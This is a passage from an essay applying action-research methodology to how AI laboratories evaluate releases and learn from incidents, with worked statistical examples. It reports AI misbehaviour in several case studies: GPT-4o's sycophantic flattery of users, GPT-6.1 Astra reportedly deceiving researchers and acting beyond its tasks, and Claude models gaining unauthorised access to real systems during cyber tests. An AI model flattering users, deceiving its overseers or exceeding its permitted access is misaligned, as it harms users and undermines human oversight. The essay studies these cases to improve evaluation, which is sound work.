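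Small samples are much less of a problem for a laboratory with millions of conversations. But it may well repeat the school's other mistake of comparing different people, since this year's users of the new model are not the same group as last year's users of the old one. A larger sample would not correct for that. Regression to the mean can also occur at this scale. If a popular video encourages people to quit their medicine, the laboratory will see an unusually bad month, and the next month will probably be better even if retraining the model achieved nothing.

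Of the five validities, the teachers had a reasonable case for catalytic validity, and for democratic validity as far as the staff were concerned. That would support a claim that they had learned to work together, but to claim that the new teaching worked they needed process validity, which they did not have. Newton and Burgess mention a view that action research should be judged by its emotional and social effects, such as the pride and dignity of participants. They reply that the teachers' feelings are not evidence about the pupils. Similarly, a release can leave a safety team more confident and more skilled without making users any safer.

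### What published studies report

One school's case is only an anecdote, but reviews of many studies have found similar problems. *Teachers’ classroom-based action research* cites Foster's 1999 review of 25 studies by teachers. Foster found that nearly all the reports lacked enough evidence for their key claims, and that some of their causal claims were unconvincing.

De Vries reviewed 30 studies of information systems published in leading journals between 2000 and 2006, including only those whose authors explicitly said they had done action research. He compared the studies with six principles he had assembled from earlier proposals. These covered the foundations of the research, the agreement between researcher and client, the cycle of inquiry, the use of theory, change through action, and learning through reflection.

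The researchers used theory less as their projects went on. Nineteen studies used it to diagnose the problem, 13 to design the intervention, 8 to evaluate the results and only 4 to reflect on them. This is worrying because evaluation and reflection are where researchers can find out that a theory was wrong. A team that uses a theory to diagnose a problem and never returns to the theory has applied it without testing it. Our hypothetical laboratory would do this if it blamed its model's agreeableness on the people who rated the answers, gave them new instructions, and then looked only at whether complaints fell. Complaints might fall for other reasons, and the laboratory would still believe the raters had been the cause.

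An action research project does not always need a theory at the start. Four of the studies built a theory from their data, and De Vries notes that some researchers think theoretical preconceptions can be counterproductive early in a project. But he recommends that future studies use theory more in evaluation and reflection.

In De Vries's tables, 24 of the 30 papers evaluate the project's success in some way, but only 11 of those document an assessment of the organisation after the intervention. For the others, readers have to take the success largely on trust.

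None of the 30 papers addressed whether the people involved had agreed on ethical issues. Hult and Lennung's definition of action research, which De Vries quotes, includes such an agreement, so strictly speaking, none of the papers shows that its project met the whole definition.

Almost two-thirds of the studies followed the principles partly or completely, while about a third scored quite low on nearly all of them. Their authors had called all 30 studies action research and had published them in a well-regarded journal. So if an AI laboratory announced that it was doing action research, outsiders would have little reason to trust its lessons more than before.

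De Vries did not aim for a representative sample, so his proportions may not hold for action research in general. He also coded only the papers about the projects, and some researchers may well have settled the ethical questions with their participants but left this out of an article with a tight word limit. He used the papers because they were the only public record, and most people who want to judge a laboratory's deployment lessons have to rely on its publications for the same reason.

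### Whether the criteria lead to knowledge

Critics have long doubted that action research produces knowledge, and *Tackling a lingering infirmity* (Hogan and Malone, 2022) still treats its warrant in education as a recurring problem. One complaint is that its criteria are too loose, or that they are moral standards presented as scientific ones. *Empathetic validity in practitioner research* (Dadds, 2008) gives this complaint some support by connecting validity with emotional change. Dadds admires projects that created empathy, including one after which trainee doctors understood the needs of people with Alzheimer's disease far better. Creating empathy is worthwhile, but a moving story can do so without being accurate, so a study could have empathetic validity and still be wrong.

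Hammersley (2004), in *Action research*, raises a different objection, that inquiry and action sometimes require different things, so anyone who treats them as equal partners will end up in a contradiction. He argues that researchers have to put one first, and he considers either order legitimate. He accepts that people often begin an inquiry because something has gone wrong in practice, and he rejects the ancient Greek idea that contemplation is superior to practical life.

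The laboratory in the medicine example could face this choice within weeks. Suppose it gives the retrained model to half its users, and early figures suggest that the new model is safer. The laboratory should keep the other half on the old model for another two months if it wants to find out how much safer the new one is, but it should switch everyone now if it wants to protect patients. On Hammersley's view, switching everyone is acceptable, but it puts action first, so the laboratory should claim to know correspondingly less.

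Some action researchers are just as critical. Greenwood (2002), in *Action research*, accuses colleagues of feeling morally superior to conventional researchers while being complacent about theory, method and validity. Greenwood thinks a project can benefit people and still be poor research. A laboratory sincerely committed to safety could become complacent in the same way.

Defenders have two good replies. Feldman (2007), in *Validity and Quality in Action Research*, argues that researchers must ask whether their results are valid because action research has a moral and political side. Newton and Burgess quote him as saying that he would accept much of a report because it is credible and persuasive, but would want evidence that its claims about how and what to teach are accurate. This answers the charge of looseness by requiring more evidence for some claims than for others. Lessons from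 deployment about what makes a safeguard work are among the claims that need more evidence.

The other reply is that some of the apparently moral criteria also help researchers find the truth. If patients tell the laboratory that they stop treatment because of the cost, they give it a hypothesis that its engineers might never have thought of. Democratic validity is useful here for finding hypotheses, which the laboratory still has to test.

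Martí and Villasante (2009) take a more flexible position in *Quality in Action Research*, arguing that the right criteria depend on who is evaluating the research and why. Academics may ask whether a study is rigorous, participants whether it works in practice, and funders whether those participants were satisfied. This makes sense for a community group that wants to improve its own project, but it would be too lenient for an AI laboratory that could choose its own audience, because the laboratory could always pick the easiest question to answer. Someone deciding whether to rely on the laboratory's safeguard needs to know whether what it learned is true and will hold for the next model.

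Martí and Villasante insist that the quality of a social process differs from the quality of a research design. They describe community projects in Spain that cut their links with universities and other outsiders and ended up "dying of success". The more rewarding and innovative projects combined their own reflection with that of outsiders.

### The case for controlled experiments

In Anderson's account, the US National Research Council declared in 2002 that experiments with random assignment were the gold standard for research. A sceptic with a similar view might conclude that outsiders should ignore all these validities and demand controlled experiments. The usual reply is that experiments are often impractical. *Rigour and relevance in action research*, one of the Resource papers in action research, presents the method as a rigorous choice where experiments are very hard to carry out.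 Its example is a consultant who joins an organisation without knowing its problems and comes to understand them only slowly.

That defence is good for the consultant but weaker for an AI laboratory, because a laboratory can often randomise a change across its users, as with the fraud filter. Where it can do this safely, an experiment is the best way to achieve process validity for a claim about cause and effect. Action research does not rule this out. According to Hammersley, action researchers in American education in the 1950s took quantitative measurement and causal analysis as their ideal, though they adapted it for practical use.

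Even a well-run experiment compares models only on the measures the laboratory chose. If it counts how often the model suggests seeing a doctor, the retrained version will score higher, because the laboratory trained it to do that. The result would not show that people who can't afford their medicine are no better off. To find this out, the laboratory would need to talk to patients before deciding what to measure.

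In the first weeks after many releases, a laboratory is in much the same situation as the consultant, because nobody knows yet what has gone wrong. It has to explore, and it would be unreasonable to demand a randomised trial of a problem it hasn't identified. If it later has an explanation to test but still can't run an experiment, it should say why and make a more modest claim.

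## What makes a series of releases a cycle of inquiry

A laboratory can release a model, find a fault and release a better model without learning more about the cause of the fault. Action researchers also work in loops, and they have fairly specific ideas about what should happen in each one.

### The five phases

Susman and Evered divided action research into five phases: diagnosing, action planning, action taking, evaluating and specifying learning. Baskerville (1999) describes each phase in *Investigating Information Systems with Action Research*.

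Before the first phase, the researchers and their client agree on the project's limits and on how freely the researchers may publish. They then diagnose the problem, which includes forming a working hypothesis about its causes. Next, they plan actions that should relieve the problem if the hypothesis is right. After taking those actions, they evaluate whether the expected effects occurred and whether the problem got better. If the problem got better, they also have to ask whether their actions were the only cause, since an organisation does many other things at the same time. Finally, they specify what they learned from both success and failure, for the organisation and for other researchers.

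Baskerville illustrates this with a project of his own. A government organisation had twice failed to work out what it needed from a new database, and its staff had grown hostile to analysts. His team blamed the failures partly on analysts who had not checked their designs with users, so it built quick prototypes for the staff to try. Managers and users liked them, but the programmers could not keep up with the changing specification and threatened to quit. The team revised its theory and in later rounds gave the programmers fixed rules for turning a diagram of the data into screens. If the team had looked only at how much users liked the prototypes, it would have counted the first round as a success and continued with a process that was about to collapse.

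In *Action research as an approach in design science*, Järvinen (2005) reports that Susman and Evered considered all five phases necessary. Repetition is less essential. Järvinen also describes Baskerville and Wood-Harper's view that it can't be part of the definition, because the first round may turn out well enough. A laboratory could therefore learn something from a single release, but even twenty releases would not amount to an inquiry if nobody formed a hypothesis. Further rounds still help show how widely a result holds. Kock, McQueen and Scott argue in *Can action research be made more rigorous in a positivist sense?* that repeating the cycle lets researchers gradually broaden a study's scope and so make its findings more general.

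Davison, Martinsons and Kock (2004), in *Principles of canonical action research*, made the cycle one of five principles for judging such work. Davison, Martinsons and Malaurent (2021), in *Improving Action Research by Integrating Methods*, revised the criteria under each principle. Under the revised criteria, researchers follow the five phases or justify any departure from them. They make an independent diagnosis and explicitly base their actions on it. After reflecting on the outcome, they decide explicitly whether to begin another cycle. They end the project because they have met its objectives or for another clearly stated reason. They specify those objectives, and the measures for judging them, in the agreement with the client. The 47 criteria are guidelines, and Davison and his co-authors say that nobody should reject a paper just because it misses one or more of them.

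Action researchers often neglect the decision to stop. De Vries's table of 30 published studies lists the criteria for continuing or finishing in only six cases, and five of those six mention only whether the researchers had solved the practical problem. That criterion is risky for a laboratory, which can often make a problem go away without finding its cause.

### What an ordinary release leaves out

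None of these authors was writing about AI companies, so the comparison with a product release is an inference.

| Phase | What it requires | What an ordinary release usually has |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing | A hypothesis about the cause of a problem | A list of complaints and requested features |
| Action planning | Actions that follow from the hypothesis | Improvements that did well in tests |
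| Action taking | A documented change | The release itself |
| Evaluating | A check for the expected effects and for other causes | Figures for usage, satisfaction and incidents |
| Specifying learning | A statement of which beliefs survived | Release notes and plans for the next version |

Product teams act quickly and measure a lot, in some ways better than academics do. They tend to be weakest in the first and last phases of the cycle. If nobody has proposed a cause for a problem, the evaluation can show that a figure rose or fell, but there is no explanation for the result to confirm or refute.

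Baskerville similarly distinguishes action research from consulting. Consultants recommend what has worked for them in similar situations, while action researchers act on a theory that is still untested. Consultants also owe loyalty only to the client, and their projects give them private knowledge they can sell. A product team is closer to the consultants in both respects, which is fine as long as the company claims only to have fixed a problem.

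### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update days later because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained what had happened in a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then at more length on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The software developer Willison (2025), writing under the same title, called the short statement "relatively thin" and compared the longer one to a good postmortem of a technical outage.

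OpenAI wanted the update to make GPT-4o's default personality feel more intuitive and effective. That is a reasonable goal, but it contains no hypothesis about what was wrong with the old personality. OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. The update also added another reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

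Before the launch, offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one, and the small number who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about the change in its tone and style, but their testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. No test in the launch process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for a while and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

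OpenAI had to decide whether to launch an update that had done well in automated tests and A/B tests but made a few testers uneasy. It launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and it has since said that this was the wrong decision. Willison thinks its biggest mistake was giving the test results more weight than the testers' concerns.

The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and it had just trained the model partly on the same kind of feedback. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on that measure whether or not it had become more helpful.

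The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

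Restoring the old version solved the practical problem, and OpenAI could have stopped there under the most common criterion in De Vries's table. It went on to diagnose the cause, and its diagnosis changed within the week. In the short statement, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. In the May account, it said that the changes might have together caused the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought that the user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

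The later diagnosis is better because it is specific enough to test. OpenAI called it an early assessment, and the May account reports no experiment that separates the effects of the various changes. It is also unclear how new this use of the feedback buttons was. In the short statement, OpenAI described this feedback as a normal part of shaping its models, but Willison was surprised by the May account because he took it to mean that OpenAI was using the feedback this way for the first time.

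OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results looked good and the evidence against the model was only qualitative. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

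The sycophancy tests follow directly from what went wrong. The lesson about listening to testers is plausible but harder to judge, because testers may also have felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. A record of what the testers thought of each one would help show how well their unease predicts problems.

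In May 2025, OpenAI could not yet say whether the changes had worked. Its account that month said that its tests for hallucination and deception had mostly served to track progress and had not directly blocked launches. There is some evidence that it later acted on its promise to block launches. In September 2026, nearly seventeen months later, it cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had reportedly tried to deceive its researchers, though by then it may have had reasons other than the promise. The cancellation doesn't show that OpenAI's models had become less sycophantic, since a model can stop flattering people and still deceive them, or the reverse.

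OpenAI could check whether the sycophancy tests work by running them on the withdrawn version of GPT-4o, which ought to fail. That is only a minimum, because the tests' designers knew about that version and could have built the tests around it. A more demanding check would use another sycophantic model that the designers had never seen, along with some models that are friendly but not sycophantic and ought to pass.

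### When the model, the users and the measures all change

Suppose a laboratory has a good test for some fault and reports that the fault has become less common in real use since its latest release. The model has changed, but the users and the laboratory's way of counting may have changed too.

Suppose the fault occurs in 2% of casual chats and 14% of chats in which people ask for advice. If chats are split evenly between the two kinds, the overall rate is 0.50 × 2% + 0.50 × 14% = 8%. If casual chats then grow to 75% of the total, the overall rate falls to 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 14% = 5%. The fault seems to have become much rarer, although the model is no better at either kind of chat.

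The overall rate can even fall while the model gets worse at both:

| | Casual chats | Advice chats | Mix | Overall rate | Rate at the old 50/50 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old release | 2% | 14% | 50/50 | 8% | 8% |
| New release, no better | 2% | 14% | 75/25 | 5% | 8% |
| New release, worse | 3% | 17% | 75/25 | 6.5% | 10% |

The school made the same mistake when it compared two different sets of pupils. The mix of uses does shift. In May 2025 OpenAI said that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. In the example, if the share of advice rose from 25% to 50%, the overall rate would rise from 5% to 8%, and an unchanged model would look worse.

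The last column of the table shows the simplest repair, reweighting. The laboratory takes the rates it observed for each kind of chat after the new release and applies them to the old mix. Reweighting corrects only for differences the laboratory has recorded. Suppose the advice chats were originally half about serious matters, with a fault rate of 20%, and half about trivial ones, with a rate of 8%, which gives the original 14% overall. If three quarters of them are now trivial, the rate for advice falls to 11%, and the reweighted total comes to 6.5%. The laboratory would announce an improvement from 8% to 6.5% even though the model was no better.

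A new model can also change the mix of chats, for instance by being so agreeable that more people confide in it. Reweighting would then remove part of the model's real effect on its users. The reweighted figure would still be useful for judging how the model handles a given kind of chat, but not how much harm the release did overall.

Changes in measurement need a different fix. If the old classifier caught 90% of faulty chats and the new one catches 60%, a true fault rate that stays at 8% will appear to fall from 7.2% to 4.8%. The laboratory can check for this by running the new classifier on a stored sample of old chats.

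### What a controlled comparison can add

In *Resource papers in action research*, one writer argues that planned change gives researchers another opportunity to find out that they are wrong, but does not claim that action research can yield causal explanations. AI laboratories are often better able to identify causes, because they can give different versions of a model to different people at the same time.

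If the laboratory chooses at random who gets the new model, the two groups will start with about the same mix of casual and advice chats. They will also be about the same in ways the laboratory has not thought of, such as how much of the advice is serious or trivial. A news story that sends worried people to the chatbot will affect both groups. If the laboratory scores both groups with the same classifier, a difference larger than chance would produce is probably due to the model.

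The groups have to be large enough to reveal the change. If a change cuts a fault from 8% to 7%, a comparison of 1,000 chats with each model will probably miss it, because the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. With 100,000 chats each, the standard error is about 0.12 points, so the improvement would be easy to detect. Rare faults are much harder to compare, even with groups this large. A fault that occurs in one chat in 100,000 would, nearly half the time, appear in only one of the two groups by chance, even if both models were equally prone to it.

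Kock, Avison and Malaurent (2017), in *Positivist Information Systems Action Research*, list low statistical power, the problem in these examples, among the main obstacles to quantitative action research. They also mention influences at several levels. For example, one person's chats with a chatbot tend to resemble one another, so 100,000 chats from 2,000 people contain less information than 100,000 chats from 100,000 people. But they say an advantage of action research is that it helps to identify omitted variables. A researcher who talked to users might well notice that their requests for advice had become more trivial, a change that reweighting the recorded categories could not reveal.

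Some effects take longer to appear than an A/B test lasts. A laboratory can look for them with a holdback group, a small random share of users who stay on the old version after everyone else moves to the new one. OpenAI's short statement explained that the company had neglected how interactions develop over time, which a holdback group could help measure. If flattery pleases people in the first week and makes them dependent by the third month, a comparison over a few days will favour the flattering model, while a three-month holdback could show the damage. However, people in the holdback group may use the new version elsewhere or change their habits after friends tell them about it. They also go without any safety improvements in the new version, so the laboratory needs to decide beforehand what would make it end the comparison early.

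None of this helps with faults that nobody is measuring. OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update compared people who had the update with people who didn't, but it missed the sycophancy. The company later said the test did not have the right signals to show it.

Comparing whole versions also can't show which part of an update was responsible. OpenAI named three candidate improvements: feedback, memory and fresher data. It said that changes that looked harmless separately may have done harm together, in which case testing each change alone would miss the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the feedback signal and the memory change each add nothing to the rate of sycophancy alone but add six percentage points together. Adding either one to the old model would have no effect, but removing either one from the new model would remove all six points, so it would make no sense to ask which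 caused most of the harm. To find such a pattern among three changes before release, a laboratory could train all eight combinations, or save money by training only the full update and three versions that each leave out one change.

### Kock's three threats

Critics have long made similar complaints about action research. McKay and Marshall's *The dual imperatives of action research* (2001) lists several, including that the method cannot establish causes, that its findings are hard to generalise and that researchers may be biased. McKay and Marshall, who are committed action researchers, share some of the concern about quality.

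Kock (2004), in *The three threats of action research*, calls the dangers uncontrollability, contingency and subjectivity. Roughly, researchers do not fully control the situation they study, their findings may depend on the circumstances of one place, and their involvement may bias their judgement. All three apply to a chatbot release. The laboratory doesn't control what people ask, a finding about one model's users may not hold for the next model's, and the staff who interpret the results have often spent months building the model they are judging.

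Kock proposes three remedies, which he calls unit of analysis, grounded theory and multiple iterations. Again, we can only infer how they would work in an AI laboratory.

The unit of analysis is the thing that a study counts and compares. Whether a laboratory should count chats, users or releases depends on the lesson. If the lesson is that GPT-4o was more sycophantic in chats about personal problems, the unit is the chat, and there are millions of chats. If the lesson is that a company should delay an update when its testers feel uneasy, the unit is the update, and OpenAI had five in a year. All the chats from one update then count as a single case.

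In grounded theory, researchers build an explanation by systematically coding the data, so that they don't simply impose the one they started with. A laboratory could ask several people to read a sample of chats and label what went wrong, without telling them which version produced each chat or what the engineers suspected. The readers might report that the model was giving in to angry users, even though the engineers had been looking for flattery. The laboratory would then need fresh chats to test that idea.

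Multiple iterations help researchers see whether a result recurs when conditions vary. This is harder with AI models than with organisations, because a laboratory may change most of the model between rounds. If a fix for sycophancy works in three successive models with different training data and users, that is decent evidence that it is robust. But if it fails in the third, the laboratory can't easily tell whether the fix was never effective or the new model needed a different one. Keeping one earlier model in the comparison would make failures easier to interpret.

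### When to stop

A laboratory that works in cycles has to decide when to withhold a model, when to try again and when to consider a question answered. OpenAI recently withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement, especially in handling tasks without human help. In internal tests, however, the model reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks it had been given. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a similar explanation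 from *The New York Times*.

The cancellation is evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a launch. It was presumably expensive, and a company that treated every result as good news would not have done it. OpenAI also acted earlier than in the GPT-4o case, responding to internal tests before the public had the model.

But outsiders can't tell from a phrase like "didn't quite meet the bar" where the bar was or when OpenAI set it. Suppose a laboratory decides before testing that it will not release a model that deceives its testers in more than one task in a thousand. Anyone who later sees the test results can check whether it kept to the rule. If the laboratory instead decides what is acceptable after seeing the results, it can be strict with one model and lenient with the next, perhaps without noticing. A bar set in advance will sometimes turn out to be wrong. The laboratory can move it, as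 long as it gives its reasons and doesn't apply the new bar to results it has already seen.

The rule also has to cover what happens after a failure. Suppose a test wrongly passes a faulty model 20% of the time. If a laboratory keeps adjusting and retesting the model without removing the fault, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A pass on the fifth attempt is therefore much weaker evidence than a pass on the first. The laboratory could limit the number of attempts or use new tests for each one.

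Davison and colleagues require an explicit decision about whether to run another cycle. This requirement is useful because developers can keep studying a model after abandoning it. OpenAI, for example, could learn a good deal by finding out why GPT-6.1 Astra deceived its testers.

OpenAI was right to withdraw the GPT-4o update before it understood what had gone wrong, but it would need much stronger evidence to treat the cause as settled. Davison and his co-authors also want researchers to check on a project's progress some time after it ends. OpenAI could do this for sycophancy by running the same tests on each new model, including in long personal conversations, which it had not prioritized before April 2025.

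## Recording ideas in advance and how they change

When a laboratory says that a release changed its mind, it is also claiming to have believed something different before, which outsiders can rarely check. People remember their old opinions badly, and a company may prefer to remember having been cautious or far-sighted. OpenAI and its former policy lead still disagree about what OpenAI believed when it withheld GPT-2, and other people can judge who is right only because some documents from 2019 survive.

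Peter Checkland and Sue Holwell, two systems researchers in Britain, made this problem central to their 1998 account of action research. They argued that outsiders should be able to follow a study from its starting ideas to its findings, and they called this property recoverability.

### Ideas, method and area of concern

Checkland and Holwell divide any piece of research into a framework of ideas (F), a methodology for applying those ideas (M) and an area of concern (A) to which the researchers apply them. According to Holwell (2004), in *Themes, iteration and recoverability in action research*, researchers first declare F and M, then enter a real situation, try to improve it together with the people there, and use F and M to make sense of what happens.

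In the earlier example, a laboratory's chatbot agrees too readily with people who plan to stop taking a prescribed medicine. Those people and their conversations are A. F might be the belief that the model agrees because the people who rated its answers during training preferred agreement. M would be the plan for acting on that belief, which is to give the raters new instructions, retrain the model, and compare how often the old and new versions go along with a dangerous plan.

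The laboratory could learn something about A, F or M. It might learn about A by discovering that many patients can't afford their medicine. It might find that the new model agrees as often as the old one even though the raters now penalise agreement, which would count against F. Or it might find a fault in M, such as a measure that counts a sympathetic tone as agreement. Champion and Stowell (2003), in *Validating Action Research Field Studies*, report Checkland's view that all three may change during a study.

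Researchers need to declare their ideas early because those ideas may change. Suppose a laboratory wrote down in March that its raters had caused a fault in its model, and found in June that new instructions for the raters made no difference. Anyone who reads the record can see that its explanation failed. If it wrote nothing down, it can say in June that the fault comes from pretraining and that its staff had long suspected this. Some of them may have, but outsiders can't tell. Checkland and Holwell conclude that without an open declaration beforehand, it is difficult to see how the results of action research can be "more than anecdotal".

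It is less clear whether researchers must also declare A. Holwell describes them declaring F and M and then entering the situation, but Champion and Stowell quote Checkland as wanting all three "declared in advance". A laboratory often can't name its area of concern before a release, because it expects to find one in its logs afterwards. It could sensibly adapt the method by declaring F and M after noticing a problem but before changing anything in response. An engineer could write this declaration in a paragraph on the day of the patch.

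Champion and Stowell also answer an objection from Zmud, who argued that setting out a well-defined research model in advance implies that the team already knows the solution. They reply that he confuses a model with a solution, and that he himself wants teams to arrive with relevant theories and methods. The reply seems right, although people who have written down a theory may still look mainly for evidence about it. Checkland wanted inquiry to be agnostic, meaning researchers should not steer what they learn towards an outcome they desire, which will be hard for a company with a product to sell.

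### Neither repetition nor a good story

Holwell places recoverability between the repeatability that natural scientists aim for and the plausibility that is enough for a storyteller. Action researchers usually can't offer repeatability, but Holwell says they have to offer more than plausibility. They can do so by letting any interested outsider reconstruct how they got from their declared ideas to their findings.

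Suppose the laboratory reports, plausibly, that complaints about medical advice fell because the retrained model now asks people why they want to stop their treatment. To make this claim recoverable, the laboratory would have to publish the belief it started from, the retraining it did, the measure it chose, and the dates on which it changed any of them. An outsider might then notice that the laboratory switched to a new measure a week after the old one had shown no improvement, which would leave the explanation just as plausible but give much less reason to believe it.

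A study can be recoverable, meaning that outsiders can trace its inferences, and still be wrong. Checkland and Holwell concede that credibility, consensus and coherence don't support as strong a claim as results that anyone can replicate. Laboratories should therefore treat recoverability as a minimum. A traceable account isn't enough when they can also repeat part of what happened, for instance by replaying a recorded task from the middle.

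Champion and Stowell argue that recoverability also leaves out how people conducted the inquiry. Their checklist, PEArL, covers participation, engagement, authority, relationships and learning. They want a record of who took part, whom the researchers excluded and why, and what constraints they worked under. A laboratory could document every step of a launch decision without recording that the only team to object had no authority to delay the launch.

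### Four years in the health service

Holwell illustrates recoverability with a research programme on the UK's National Health Service (NHS). The programme began in the first year of the NHS's internal market, in which some parts of the service bought care for a local population and others, such as hospitals and general practitioners, provided it under contract. Seven researchers from several disciplines wanted to understand how the contracting relationship was developing and how to improve it.

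The researchers started with a simple model of contracting that reflected their own interests, and used it to structure interviews with 60 people. They used the interviews to build a richer model, dated 1993. They then worked with NHS organisations on projects in areas such as mental health services and clinical nutrition. Two of the projects led to a still richer model, dated 1995. Finally, they repeated the interviews, added some new sites, and drew general conclusions.

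According to Holwell, the 1993 model expressed what people in the NHS hoped for at the end of the first year, and the 1995 model made sense of what they had two years later. Outsiders can compare the two to see what changed. If the team had interviewed people only in 1995, many would probably have remembered expecting roughly what they got.

The programme is less convincing as a test of the team's ideas. The team built the 1995 model from two projects, and Holwell says that findings from the ten others also made sense in terms of it. That could be decent evidence for the model if Holwell said what finding would have failed to fit. Without that, the findings might have made just as much sense in terms of any diagram general enough to cover almost everything that happens between a buyer and a seller.

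Some details are also hard to recover. Holwell counts 30 sites in one place and 20 organisations in another, and either ten or twelve projects. One organisation can have several sites, so the first two counts may be consistent, but a reader who wanted to retrace the programme would have to ask for clarification. Even researchers who care about recoverability can lose track of four years of work. A laboratory would do better to keep dated notes as it works than to assemble an account at the end.

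### Changing an action or an assumption

In the 1970s the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished single-loop from double-loop learning. The usual example of single-loop learning is a thermostat that turns on the heating whenever a room falls below 20 degrees, which corrects the temperature but keeps the setting. In double-loop learning, someone also asks whether 20 degrees is the right setting. An AI laboratory is doing single-loop learning when it blocks a phrase that people use to get past a filter. If the staff decide that no list of phrases will stop determined users, and build another kind of safeguard, that is double-loop learning because they have revised an assumption.

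Most faults need only a correction, and a laboratory that rethought its assumptions after every bug would get little fixed. But a company that says it has learned something about alignment is usually claiming that one of its assumptions changed, and a patch isn't evidence of such a change.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives a good example of a revised method. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by using an AI agent to search for tests with possible internet access and scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

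Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to cybersecurity, instead of scanning only the missing set. In effect, it gave up the assumption that it knew which tests to look at. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

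Anthropic stated what it had done, how that had failed and what it did instead. Finding the four incidents again was also a useful check on the search, because missing any of them would have shown that the search was inadequate. It is a weaker check of whether the search would find unfamiliar kinds of incident, since its designers already knew about these four.

Argyris and Schön also distinguished the theory people give when asked what guides their actions (their espoused theory) from the theory an observer infers from what they do (their theory in use). A published safety policy is an espoused theory. When OpenAI launched its sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease, its theory in use was that users' approval mattered more than the testers' unease, even if its staff would have said otherwise beforehand. Outsiders therefore need to see a laboratory's decisions as well as its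 stated beliefs.

Another useful distinction, between focal and instrumental theories, comes from Davison and colleagues' *The roles of theory in canonical action research* (2012), which illustrates it with a project in two public relations firms. Roughly, researchers base their intervention on the focal theory and use instrumental theories to help carry it out. In the medicine example, the belief about the raters is focal, and the belief that a classifier can recognise dangerous agreement is instrumental. If the count of bad conversations doesn't fall after retraining, either belief could be wrong, and a team attached to its idea about the raters will be tempted to blame the classifier. The team should say in advance how it would find out which belief is wrong, for example by having people read a few hundred of the conversations.

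### Whether the new theory predicts anything

A team can also revise a theory to avoid giving it up. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought scientists were entitled to protect a central theory by adjusting the assumptions around it. He called a research programme progressive if these adjustments led to new predictions and some of those predictions came true, and degenerating if the adjustments only accounted for one awkward result after another.

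In the 1840s, for example, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, proposed an unseen planet and calculated its position. In 1846, astronomers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. He later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. This was also a respectable revision because it gave astronomers a place to look, but Vulcan does not exist. Claiming afterward that Vulcan was too faint to see would have protected the theory without predicting anything.

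Suppose that new instructions for the raters fail to make the medical chatbot less agreeable, and the laboratory decides that the chatbot's pretraining data is the cause. If so, the laboratory should be able to check that the base model already agrees too readily, before any rater has influenced it. If the laboratory says only that the problem goes deeper than it had thought, it has revised its theory without making a prediction.

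### A record of theory change

Together, these arguments suggest that a laboratory should keep a short, dated record for any lesson it plans to rely on. None of these theorists prescribes this exact form, and applying it to AI laboratories is an inference.

The record would begin with the laboratory's prior belief, in the words it used at the time. It would then give the observation that conflicted with that belief and the rival explanations the staff considered, including ordinary ones such as a change in the classifier. The revised belief would follow, along with a new prediction based on it. Finally, the laboratory would state what result would make it reverse the revision. This last entry is necessary because a prediction can fail for minor reasons, and the laboratory should decide beforehand which failures to take seriously.

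All this might fill one page. That would be excessive for every patch, but not for a lesson the company will use to justify removing a safeguard or releasing a stronger model. De Vries found that researchers used theory least when reflecting on their results, which suggests that few people will write the later entries unless required to.

### Replaying an incident

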